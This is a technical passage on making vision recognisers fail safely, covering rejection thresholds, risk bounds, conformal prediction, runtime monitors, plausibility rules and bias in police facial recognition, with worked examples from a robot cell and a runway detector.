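To choose the point, the designer can set the highest acceptable risk and take the greatest coverage that meets it, or set the lowest coverage the factory can work with and accept the resulting risk. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* takes the second approach, minimising the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejections below a limit. A later version sets separate limits for the two classes, which would suit the cell because rejecting "empty" and rejecting "person" have quite different effects there.

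If the designer knows how harmful an error is relative to a rejection, they can add up the total harm at each threshold. If one error is as bad as 100 rejections, the threshold of 0.99 is the best of the four, because its 4 errors and 500 rejections are together as bad as 900 rejections. The total is 2,150 at 0.90 and 1,350 at 0.999. But in the robot cell, one error is as bad as 100,000 needless stops. Even the single error at 0.999 is then worse than rejecting all 2,500 answers, so the best choice is to reject them all, which means not using this classifier to run the robot.

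### A bound on the true risk

The risks at the right-hand end of such a table are calculated from very few errors. One more mistake at the 0.999 threshold would double the measured risk. A designer who wants to promise a maximum risk therefore needs an upper bound that allows for chance variation in the number of errors.

For k errors in n accepted answers, the bound b is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

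C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n, so the left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk is b. δ is the chance of being wrong that the designer will tolerate, for example 5%. With 4 errors in 2,000 accepted answers, the measured risk is 0.2%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.46%. A true risk of 0.46% would produce about nine errors on average, and four or fewer one time in 20.

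The calculation assumes that the images are independent. At ten images a second, 2,000 consecutive images cover 200 seconds and may show only one worker in one position. They contain far less evidence than 2,000 images from different days.

The bound also assumes that the designer fixed the threshold before looking at the calibration images. If the designer tries 12 thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, each has a 5% chance of producing a bound that is too low, and the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 60%. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 5%/12, the bound for 4 errors in 2,000 rises from 0.46% to about 0.64%.

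Geifman and El-Yaniv build this correction into an algorithm that finds a threshold for a chosen target risk:

1. Sort the m calibration images by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the image in the middle of the list as a trial threshold.
3. Count the errors among the answers that this threshold accepts, and calculate the upper bound with δ divided by log₂ m, rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target risk, try a lower threshold to accept more answers. Otherwise try a higher one.
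5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for log₂ m rounds (again rounded up). Return the last threshold and its bound.

For 2,500 images this takes 12 rounds. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but if the score ranks the images badly, the final bound may be far from the target.

"Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" reports tests on ImageNet with a target risk of 2% and a δ of 0.1%. It counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five highest outputs, which is a common but lenient convention. ResNet-50 then accepted 59% of the test images, and VGG-16, an older network, accepted 54%. When only the top label counted, ResNet-50 accepted 26% at the same target. These were strong results for 2017, and a more accurate classifier should accept more images at the same risk. In the published tests, the error rate on fresh images never exceeded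 the bound. However, the paper used the algorithm for several targets without correcting for the repetition. A designer who runs it six times and picks the most attractive result needs a further correction.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses calibration images, but it returns a set of labels instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. The designer chooses how often the set may miss the right label, say α = 10%. The common "split" version works as follows:

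1. For each of n calibration images, calculate a score of 1 minus the softmax output for the correct class. A high score means that the network gave the truth little weight.
2. Sort the scores and find the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and α = 10%, that is the 900th smallest. Call it s.
3. For a new image, put every class in the set whose softmax output is at least 1 − s.

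If s is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. The driving classifier that gave 48% to car, 45% to truck and 7% to pedestrian would return "car or truck". If no class reached 30%, the set would be empty.

The method needs no assumption about the network. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to rank at any of the 1,000 positions among their scores, so it ranks in the first 900 at least 90% of the time. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right label "coverage", but we use "capture rate" here to avoid confusion with the share of accepted answers.

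A fail-safe system can treat a set with one label as an answer and reject the rest, or act on a larger set if all its labels call for the same action. The robot arm could run only when the set contains just "empty cell". A 90% capture rate is an average over all sets, so single-label answers can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 500 get a single label and 80 of those labels are wrong, while 20 of the 500 larger sets don't include the right label. The capture rate is 90%, but a system that accepts only single labels has a selective risk of 16%.

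### Conformal risk control for detectors

An object detector can make several mistakes in one image, so a plain yes or no about the right label is too crude. Conformal risk control replaces it with any loss that has a known maximum B and does not increase as the designer makes the system more cautious. For a detector, the loss might be the share of people missed in an image, and a setting λ might lower the score threshold so that the detector keeps more boxes. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

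(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration image i, and the extra B counts the new image at the maximum loss. With 2,500 images, B = 1 and α = 2%, the calibration losses can total at most 49.02. No setting can meet an α below B/(n + 1), so a target of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 calibration images even if the detector makes no errors on them.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended the method to object detectors. They first set the score threshold so that the detector keeps enough boxes. They then set a margin that enlarges each box and a threshold that determines its set of labels. Because the margin and the labels depend on which boxes are kept, the calculation uses two slightly different versions of the score threshold to keep the guarantee valid.

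They calibrated two detectors on 2,500 photographs of everyday scenes from the MS-COCO collection and tested them on another 2,500. The limits were 5% for location and 5% for labels, for a combined limit of 10%. In the main results for DETR, one of the detectors, the measured risk stayed at or just under the combined limit. To ensure that DETR returned at least as many boxes as there were objects in 98% of images, the method had to keep an average of 26 boxes per image.

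Box size and the number of labels per box depended on the method for pairing predicted boxes with real objects. Pairing by position needed boxes only about 6% larger on each side, but an average of 44 labels per box. Pairing by label needed only about one label per box, but the boxes grew to 15 times their original width and height. A mixture of the two gave boxes 40% larger with nearly nine labels each. All these settings satisfied roughly the same guarantee, so the guarantee alone is little indication of whether the output is useful.

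The method limits misses but not false alarms. Any of the 26 boxes could mark a person who is not there, and one such box inside the robot cell's danger zone is enough to stop the arm.

The designer should calibrate on images that contain people, and set the loss to 1 whenever the detector misses anyone. Andéol and colleagues count the loss as zero for an image without any objects, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But if people appear in only one of every 100 images from the robot cell, a detector that missed every one of them would have an average loss of 1% and would meet a limit of 2%.

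### What the guarantee covers

A conformal guarantee holds only on average across many possible calibration sets and new images. Andéol and colleagues note that a guarantee for each image is impossible without further assumptions. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) adds that the guarantee may not hold for a subgroup, such as people in wheelchairs.

It also fails when conditions change, because the new image is then no longer just one more draw from the same source. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports a test in which researchers set thresholds on clean ImageNet photographs and applied them to altered ones:

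| Change to the photographs | Capture rate | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, moderate | 84.1% | 6.3% |
| Brightness, severe | 74.6% | 10.3% |
| Contrast, moderate | 60.0% | 17.1% |
| Contrast, severe | 5.3% | 75.7% |

Treating empty sets as rejections helps somewhat, because the system would then reject about three-quarters of the worst images. But fewer than a quarter of the sets for the remaining 24.3% contained the right label.

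Other conformal methods fail in the opposite way. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested models that match pictures with written labels, using a method that adds labels to a set until their total probability passes a threshold. The sets were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. Under the most severe noise, blur and image compression, the average fell to 86.6% for CLIP models, 75.6% for OpenCLIP models and 70.0% for SigLIP models. Under the heaviest noise, the sets grew to between 146 and 271 labels, yet the SigLIP sets contained the right one only 53% of the time. SigLIP models were among the most robust in the comparison by Zimmerli and colleagues, so a robust recogniser does not necessarily keep its conformal guarantee.

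*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each class is can also break the guarantee, even if the images of each class look the same as before. Suppose the prediction sets include the correct label for 99% of healthy scans and 60% of diseased ones. If 10% of patients have the disease, the sets include the correct label for 95.1% of all scans. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients have it, that figure drops to 79.5%.

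Some newer methods allow for a stated amount of change in conditions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested them on noisy, blurred and foggy photographs and found that they held up better than the standard method but produced larger sets, and that they too got worse as the change grew. Since nobody knows in advance how much conditions will change, it is more dependable to collect new calibration images whenever the lighting, the camera or the work clothes change, and not to rely on the old threshold in the meantime.

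### Rare targets and false alarms

A threshold that looks strict in testing can still produce mostly false alarms if the target is rare. Let r be the share of inputs that contain the target, d the share of targets that the recogniser detects, and f the share of other inputs on which it raises a false alarm. The share of alarms that are true is

r × d/(r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose one person in 10,000 carries a gun, and a weapon scanner detects 99% of guns and raises a false alarm for 1% of unarmed people. Out of a million people, 100 are armed, and the scanner catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are true. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% but detect only 80% of guns. The scanner would then raise about 100 false alarms and 80 true ones, which staff could manage much more easily, but it would miss 20 guns instead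 of one.

Two police forces using live face recognition in London appear to have had similar false positive rates but very different proportions of true alerts. The cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 (99.5%) were true, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at railway stations and got one false alert and no true ones. That is also a false positive rate of about 0.0003%, though a single alert is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed through the stations, or the software missed those who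 did.

The share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner, a local news outlet. Better software, a stricter threshold and a different watchlist could each have contributed.

A threshold cannot simply be copied from one system to another. The Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Essex Police, which uses software from a different company, Corsight, said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to keep false positives even across groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that the 0.6 figure came from tests of the Metropolitan Police's software. Results also do not always carry over from the laboratory to the street.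 Corsight's software found 89% of the people on the watchlist in laboratory tests, but only 50.7% in a police experiment with paid actors, at the force's operating threshold of 55.

### One threshold, unequal effects

A threshold that works well on average can work badly for some people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that British police use to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with custody photographs. The testers ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database of about 180,000 images, so every match above the threshold was false, and 3,513 searches for people who were in it.

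| Group | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

Within the last group, the false match rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At 0.9 there were no false matches for anyone, but the gap appeared in the rate of correct matches instead. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match mainly harms the people in the database, because they end up on a list of candidates.

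Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to police documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained about losing leads, though some of those leads were presumably false, and the police chiefs soon lowered the threshold again. In the laboratory test, moving from no threshold to 0.9 reduced the rate of correct matches by only 8 percentage points, but most of those photographs were of good quality.

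The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) responds that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every match, and that the government has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. The police inspectorate later found that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting on them. It could not establish whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

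Such differences are hard to judge from small counts. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false live alerts involved Black people, but BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force as saying that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are also too few to show that the system treats people equally, which is a reason to keep counting.

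Rejecting more answers can widen the differences in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue usually accompanied the right answer. In one, models had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Treated patients often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and then miss the fluid in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

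A higher threshold raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to name celebrities' hair colour, it lowered accuracy for the group on which the model already did worst, because the model was more confident when it was wrong about them than when it was right. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 people in such a group right, and its 50 least confident answers include 30 of the right ones. Rejecting those 50 leaves 10 right answers out of 50, so accuracy falls from 40% to 20%.

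Jones and colleagues found that rejection helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate on all of them. Their method requires a group label for each training image, which developers often lack. In the robot cell, developers could at least label the images by posture, clothing and wheelchair use, and draw a separate risk-coverage curve for each group.

Groups that are scarce in the training data may also get more rejections, because models' predictions about them tend to be less certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that handing such cases to a human is not neutral, because the human then decides them without the model's help, while everyone else's cases get that help. At a face-recognition door, the same few employees would regularly have to use their badges instead.

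### Rejection as a pretext

An organisation can also cause such rejections on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows how to train a model to report low confidence for chosen people while staying accurate for everyone else. The door's owner could use this to keep those people waiting and blame the software's caution. Checking only the model's overall accuracy would not expose the problem.

The proposed defence is to check the model's calibration. If the model is still usually right about the chosen people, its confidence in those answers will be far below its accuracy, and an auditor can measure the gap. Rabanser, whose thesis includes this work, combines the check with a cryptographic proof about the model's outputs, so that the organisation can't show the auditor a well-calibrated model and use a different one at the door. The auditor still needs test pictures of the people affected,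 because an average over everyone could hide the gap.

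## Checking inputs and outputs while the system runs

A confidence threshold depends on the recogniser's own score, which can stay high when the answer is wrong. A runtime monitor can also use other information, such as the machine's position, the appearance of the image or the values inside the network. Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three kinds, according to the question the designer wants answered:

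- Is the machine inside its operating domain, meaning the stated conditions for which its designers intended the recogniser?
- Does the image resemble the training data?
- Does the model's behaviour suggest an error?

The system can answer the first two questions before it runs the recogniser. The third requires the recogniser's internal values or its output. Thresholds on softmax or energy scores address this third question, as do most published methods for out-of-distribution detection, because they measure how the network reacts to an image. When such a method raises an alarm, an engineer cannot tell whether the image was unusual or the network misread an ordinary one.

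### Rules for the operating domain

The runway detector's operating domain is a list of written conditions. The runway must have the usual painted markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight. The aircraft must also be inside an imaginary cone that leads down to exactly one runway. Six limits define the cone:

| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
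| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Sideways path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The monitor follows a short procedure:

1. Read the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from motion sensors.
2. Compare each of the six values with its range.
3. If any value is out of range, reject the image without running the detector.

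Engineers can verify rules like these line by line, but the rules cover only conditions that somebody thought of and that the machine can measure. For example, Dario and colleagues could not check the weather because their images came with no record of it.

The same rules can filter a training set. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) lay inside the cone, and the researchers discarded the rest. In the robot cell, the rules might require that the lamps are on and that the camera has not shifted on its bracket.

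### Limits on the appearance of an image

To check whether an image resembles the training data, Dario and colleagues reduce it to four numbers:

1. For every training image, calculate the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the values of each property.
3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%.
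4. Calculate the same four numbers for each new image, and reject it if any of them is outside its limits.

A plastic bag over the robot cell's camera would remove most of the edges from the image, so the monitor would probably reject it. The monitor would probably accept an image of a forklift in the cell, even if none appeared in the training images, because four such numbers contain almost no information about which objects are present. Ferreira and colleagues likewise find that simple image statistics work well for detecting sensor defects and changes in lighting or weather, but poorly for detecting new kinds of object.

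An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them, is more likely to detect strange content because it usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so an image that is hard for the autoencoder may be easy for the recogniser, or the reverse.

### Boxes around the model's internal values

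A network processes similar pictures in similar ways, at least in its last layers. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use this to check a classifier. Their monitor stores the range of values that each class normally produces. The "boxes" in their method are ranges of numbers, unrelated to the boxes that a detector draws on a picture. The designer builds them in advance:

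1. Run the network on the training pictures and record the values in a chosen layer, keeping only pictures that the network labels correctly.
2. For each class, group similar sets of values into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every unit in the layer. These limits form a box.

During use, the monitor compares the new picture's values with the boxes for the class the network chose. It accepts the answer if the values fall inside one of these boxes and rejects it otherwise.

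In a small example from the paper, the layer has two units. Four pictures of one class give the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box for that class runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for the other class runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first unit and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If a new picture gives (0.45, 0.47) and the network chooses the first class, the monitor accepts the answer. Values of (0.20, 0.40) fit neither box, so the monitor rejects either label. Values of (0.02, 0.30) fit the second box, so the monitor rejects the answer if the network chose the first class.

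Each box needs only two stored numbers per unit, however many training pictures there are, and a check took less than a millisecond on a laptop. The designer can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. In a test with handwritten digits, where the network had learned only five of the ten, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false alarms, but larger boxes also let more unknown digits through.

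An answer can be wrong even when the values fall inside a box, because a box includes corners where there were no training pictures, and an unknown object can produce the same values as a known one. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) adds a second set of boxes around the values seen in wrong answers, so a monitor can also detect when new values resemble those from earlier mistakes.

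Leaving misclassified training pictures out of the ordinary boxes helps a little. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used a network that misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, but those few could stretch the boxes considerably. Across 54 test scenarios, leaving such pictures out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The share of alarms that were genuine stayed at about 68%.

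### The runway experiment on normal images

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on the runway detector, which was YOLOv5-n, the small version of a widely used model. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 synthetic images of five other runways, all made with Google Earth Studio. The 2,212 test images showed another 79 runways. They split the data by runway because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have made the validation too easy.

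The monitors ran in series, starting with the operating-domain rules and then the appearance check, since neither needs the detector. Images that passed both went to the detector. For each runway the detector reported, a box monitor then checked the values in the detector's last layer. The table shows the results as shares of all test images, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others and gives the share of rejected images on which the detector was wrong.

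| Monitors | Errors caught | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Operating domain and appearance | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Operating domain and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
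| Appearance and internal values | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

With random rejection, about 20% of the rejected answers would have been wrong. The operating-domain rules and the appearance check did only slightly better. The box monitor caught about as many errors as either one but rejected fewer than half as many correct answers.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement one another, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors caught largely different errors, but so would monitors that reject at random, so this alone is weak support for using all three. Adding the appearance check to the other two lowered the residual hazard from 12.7% to 10.5% and raised the availability cost from 20.3% to 31.1%. About 18% of the extra rejections were errors, the same as the error rate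 among the images the other two monitors had accepted, so on normal images the designer could have done as well by rejecting extra images at random.

The operating-domain rules would reduce availability less on real approaches that stay inside the landing cone than they did in the test, because they would reject far fewer images. About a fifth of the test images lay outside the cone. The detector got most of those right, although it was not designed to work there.

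### Why an unusual image is not the same as an error

The appearance check's poor performance fits a general argument by Guérin and colleagues that designers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, because an unusual image is only an indirect sign of an error.

It is not clear which images count as unusual. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs in steps, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the images were visibly different from the training data, but the network still labelled four out of five correctly, so a monitor that rejected them all would have discarded mostly correct answers.

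Guérin and colleagues tested how much a better detector of unusual images could help by simulating a perfect one, using their knowledge of which test images came from the original data. They applied it to mixtures of ordinary images with new objects, degraded pictures or deliberate attacks. Even for new objects, where every answer the network gives must be wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more when the unusual images were degraded or attacked. The best monitor for finding unusual images was not always the best for finding errors, so a designer who relies on published rankings for finding unusual images may choose the wrong monitor.

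Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that a classifier may lack the information needed to recognise that an object is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an aeroplane shares some of those features, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

They tested this by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showing it dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped heavily in its features. The Mahalanobis distance to the training examples separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models, ensembles and outlier exposure did not remove the basic problem.

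Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, an advantage no real monitor would have. It still could not separate the two cleanly on difficult sets of unknown images. Using only the most informative features improved the distance score by more than 10 points of AUROC on average. But the best features for one set of unknown objects made results worse on others, so a designer who doesn't know what objects the camera will encounter cannot choose these features in advance.

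### What input checks catch on degraded images

The best reply in favour of input checks comes from the second part of the runway experiment. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage to the 2,212 test images, each at three strengths, and left the recorded flight data unchanged. The operating-domain rules therefore could not notice anything, and the researchers compared only the other two monitors. Four of the 15 conditions show how much the results varied:

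| Damage | Errors without a monitor | Appearance: residual hazard | Appearance: availability cost | Internal values: residual hazard | Internal values: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Sensor noise, strong | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

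Under strong noise, the appearance check rejected every image, which was a good result because the detector was wrong on more than four out of five of them. The box monitor rejected nearly half of the right answers but only about 6% of the wrong ones, so the answers it accepted were slightly less reliable than the detector's answers overall. One probable reason is that the box monitor examines only the runways that the detector reports, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the detector reports nothing.

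With a mild change in brightness, the appearance check rejected 81% of the images, which was far too many, since seven out of ten of the rejected answers were right. Of the few answers it accepted, 23% were wrong, compared with 28% without a monitor. The residual hazard was low almost entirely because the check accepted so few answers.

Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for abnormal images because such images are relatively rare. That is reasonable for a badly failing sensor, but slightly brighter days are not rare. The designer could measure how well the detector handles brighter images and widen the brightness limits accordingly, so that the limits depend on the detector's errors as well as on how familiar the images are.

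Neither monitor fully protects against frosted-glass blur. The blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate but apparently changed the four measured properties very little. With both monitors running, the residual hazard was still 27.5%.

These results support running the appearance check before the box monitor. The appearance check takes little compute and can discard badly damaged images, which the box monitor handles poorly. The box monitor can then look for errors among the images that seem normal.

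### Predicting missed people directly

A designer who has labelled pictures can train a monitor on the recogniser's actual errors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a detector that misses people, which is the dangerous error in the robot cell.

The researchers ran the detector on tens of thousands of photographs and labelled each one by whether the detector had found everyone in it. Their monitor takes the detector's internal features and those from DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and converts each set into a vector of 64 numbers. They trained it to make the two vectors point in the same direction when the detector has found everyone, and in different directions when it has missed someone. A large angle between the vectors is therefore a warning that the detector may have missed someone.

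Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. The researchers set each monitor to reject about 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone, and measured the share of people the detector found in the photographs the monitor accepted. Three standard methods for detecting unusual inputs raised this share only slightly, to between 65.1% and 65.5%, while the trained monitor raised it to 84.5%.

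The trained monitor had an advantage over the other three because only it had learned from labelled failures. A simpler monitor trained on the same labels, using only DINO's features, reached 69.1%. The improvement comes from rejecting difficult photographs, since the monitor does not find people the detector missed. In the photographs the monitor accepted, the detector still missed more than 15% of the people, which is far too many for the robot cell.

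The advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the trained monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. For sketches, one of the standard methods did better, with 34.1% against 29.5%, presumably because very strange images are also likely to cause failures. This is another reason to keep a separate input check.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also proposes checking inside the model, but for meaningful features, specifically those that the final part of a landing network relies on. If those features are absent for a new image, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence seems high.

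### Rules about size, place and physical possibility

A system can detect some wrong answers because they describe something that could hardly exist. A plausibility rule checks the recogniser's output against knowledge about the scene. The designer can write the rule by hand or derive it from training labels.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, derived theirs from labelled driving scenes:

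1. Divide the image into 54 regions.
2. For each class and region, record whether the training labels ever place such an object there, and the smallest and largest size it has.
3. During use, flag any detected object in a region where its class never appeared, or with a size outside the recorded range.

In one scene, the detector mistook a traffic light for a van. The monitor flagged the detection because no van in that part of the training images had been so small.

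Chen and colleagues tested the rules by inserting errors into correct labels. The size rule caught 47 of 50 wrong sizes with six false alarms, and the location rule caught 27 of 34 wrong locations with five false alarms. On a detector's real output in five driving scenes, 42 of 50 size alarms and all four location alarms identified real errors. The researchers attribute the weaker location results to too little variety in the training scenes.

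Rules can also use the laws of motion. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) sets limits on how fast an object can accelerate, brake or turn. If a car's reported speed jumps from 5 to 10 m/s in 0.1 s, its acceleration would be 50 m/s², about five times that of a falling stone, so at least one of the two speeds must be wrong.

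The rule has to allow for ordinary measurement error. For short intervals, the smallest sudden speed error it can detect is

dv = a × δt + √2 × Δv

where a is the acceleration limit, δt is the time between measurements and Δv is the uncertainty of each speed. With a limit of 8 m/s², an interval of 0.1 s and an uncertainty of 1 m/s, dv is about 2.2 m/s. Buerkle and colleagues treat errors of about 3 m/s as typically dangerous, since that is roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian, so the rule would be sensitive enough. If the recogniser overstates the speed by the same amount every time, however, the calculated acceleration is zero. A second rule therefore uses the reported speed to predict the next position and checks whether the object is there. (Broader checks of consistency across images and sensors are a separate form of redundancy.)

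Other rules check whether the sensor could physically have measured what it reported. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) describes comparing the positions of objects to find impossible occlusions, such as a car that the camera supposedly detected through a lorry.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) goes further and checks a network's output by calculating the whole measurement. The network estimates a vehicle's position, size and heading from one radar reading. A physical model then calculates what the radar should have received if the estimate were right, including which sides of the vehicle are visible and how the turning wheels affect the signal. The monitor compares the location, number and strength of these expected reflections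 with those in the actual reading. If they disagree, it rotates the estimated vehicle to find a better match. On 1,192 real radar readings, this improved heading accuracy by about 19%. The monitor needs no access to the network's inner workings, so it also works after the network is retrained.

In the robot cell, plausibility rules cannot catch a missed worker because, like confidence scores, they check only what the detector reports. They can also discard a correct detection. A worker lying on the floor or standing on a pallet may have a shape and position that never occur in the training labels. If the monitor deletes that detection as implausible, the controller receives no report of a person and keeps the arm moving. The arm should therefore stop whenever the detector reports a person, even if the detection seems implausible.

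### Why the monitor should be simple and independent

A monitor can itself contain faults. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, because engineers can make a simple component highly reliable. Buerkle and colleagues add that large networks need fast processors whose correct operation is hard to guarantee, whereas a lightweight monitor can run on slower hardware that is already safety-certified.

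However, a simpler monitor can detect only some of the recogniser's errors, and the designer should use the hazard analysis to choose which ones. Buerkle and colleagues focus on position errors of at least 1 m and speed errors of about 3 m/s, because smaller ones seldom make a car's behaviour unsafe. In the robot cell, the monitor could ignore a pallet labelled as a crate and focus on any error that might hide a missed person.

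A monitor should also fail for different reasons from the recogniser. Otherwise, as with redundant models, the designer cannot multiply the two miss rates to get the combined rate. The runway detector's box monitor got worse when the detector did, catching about 20% of the detector's errors on normal images but only 6% under strong noise.

The operating-domain rules are the most independent of the three monitors because they use sensors other than the detector's camera. The appearance check uses the detector's camera but not its network. The box monitor uses both, and the designer has to rebuild its boxes whenever the detector is retrained.

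Ferreira and colleagues point out that an independent monitor, which never examines the recogniser, cannot account for the recogniser's particular weaknesses. If the detector always misses people in grey overalls, an independent check of the image will find no fault with a clear, well-lit picture of one. A box monitor or a trained failure predictor has some chance of detecting the failure. Using both types therefore makes sense, provided that the safety case doesn't treat the internal one as an independent safeguard.

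### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can reject right answers, accept wrong ones, respond too late or stop responding. The designer can measure the first two failures in advance. The effect of the other two depends on what the controller does when no response arrives in time.

If the controller runs the arm unless it receives an alarm, a crashed monitor has the same effect as one that accepts everything. It is safer for the controller to run the arm only while it receives a fresh "accept" for each image. A crash, a broken cable or a lost message then stops the arm even if nobody detects the fault.

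Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the monitor itself should also give a warning by default when its input is meaningless. Theirs accepts an image only if two lists of 64 numbers point in nearly the same direction. Random lists almost never do, so meaningless input tends to trigger a warning. A box monitor would tend to give a warning too, since random values would rarely all fit inside one box.

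Each check needs a deadline. The monitor that Chen and colleagues built took less than 0.1 s on average but 0.155 s at worst, mainly because it also tracked objects between images. They suggest reporting a time-out and moving on to the next image. In the robot cell, the controller would have to treat each time-out as a rejection. At ten images a second, if 1% of the checks were late and each late check stopped the arm, the arm would stop about every ten seconds.

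Running the monitor less often would save computing time, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest this for their method because it has to run two large models. But checking only every third image could delay the check for a missed person by up to 0.2 s, during which they would walk another 32 cm at 1.6 m/s.

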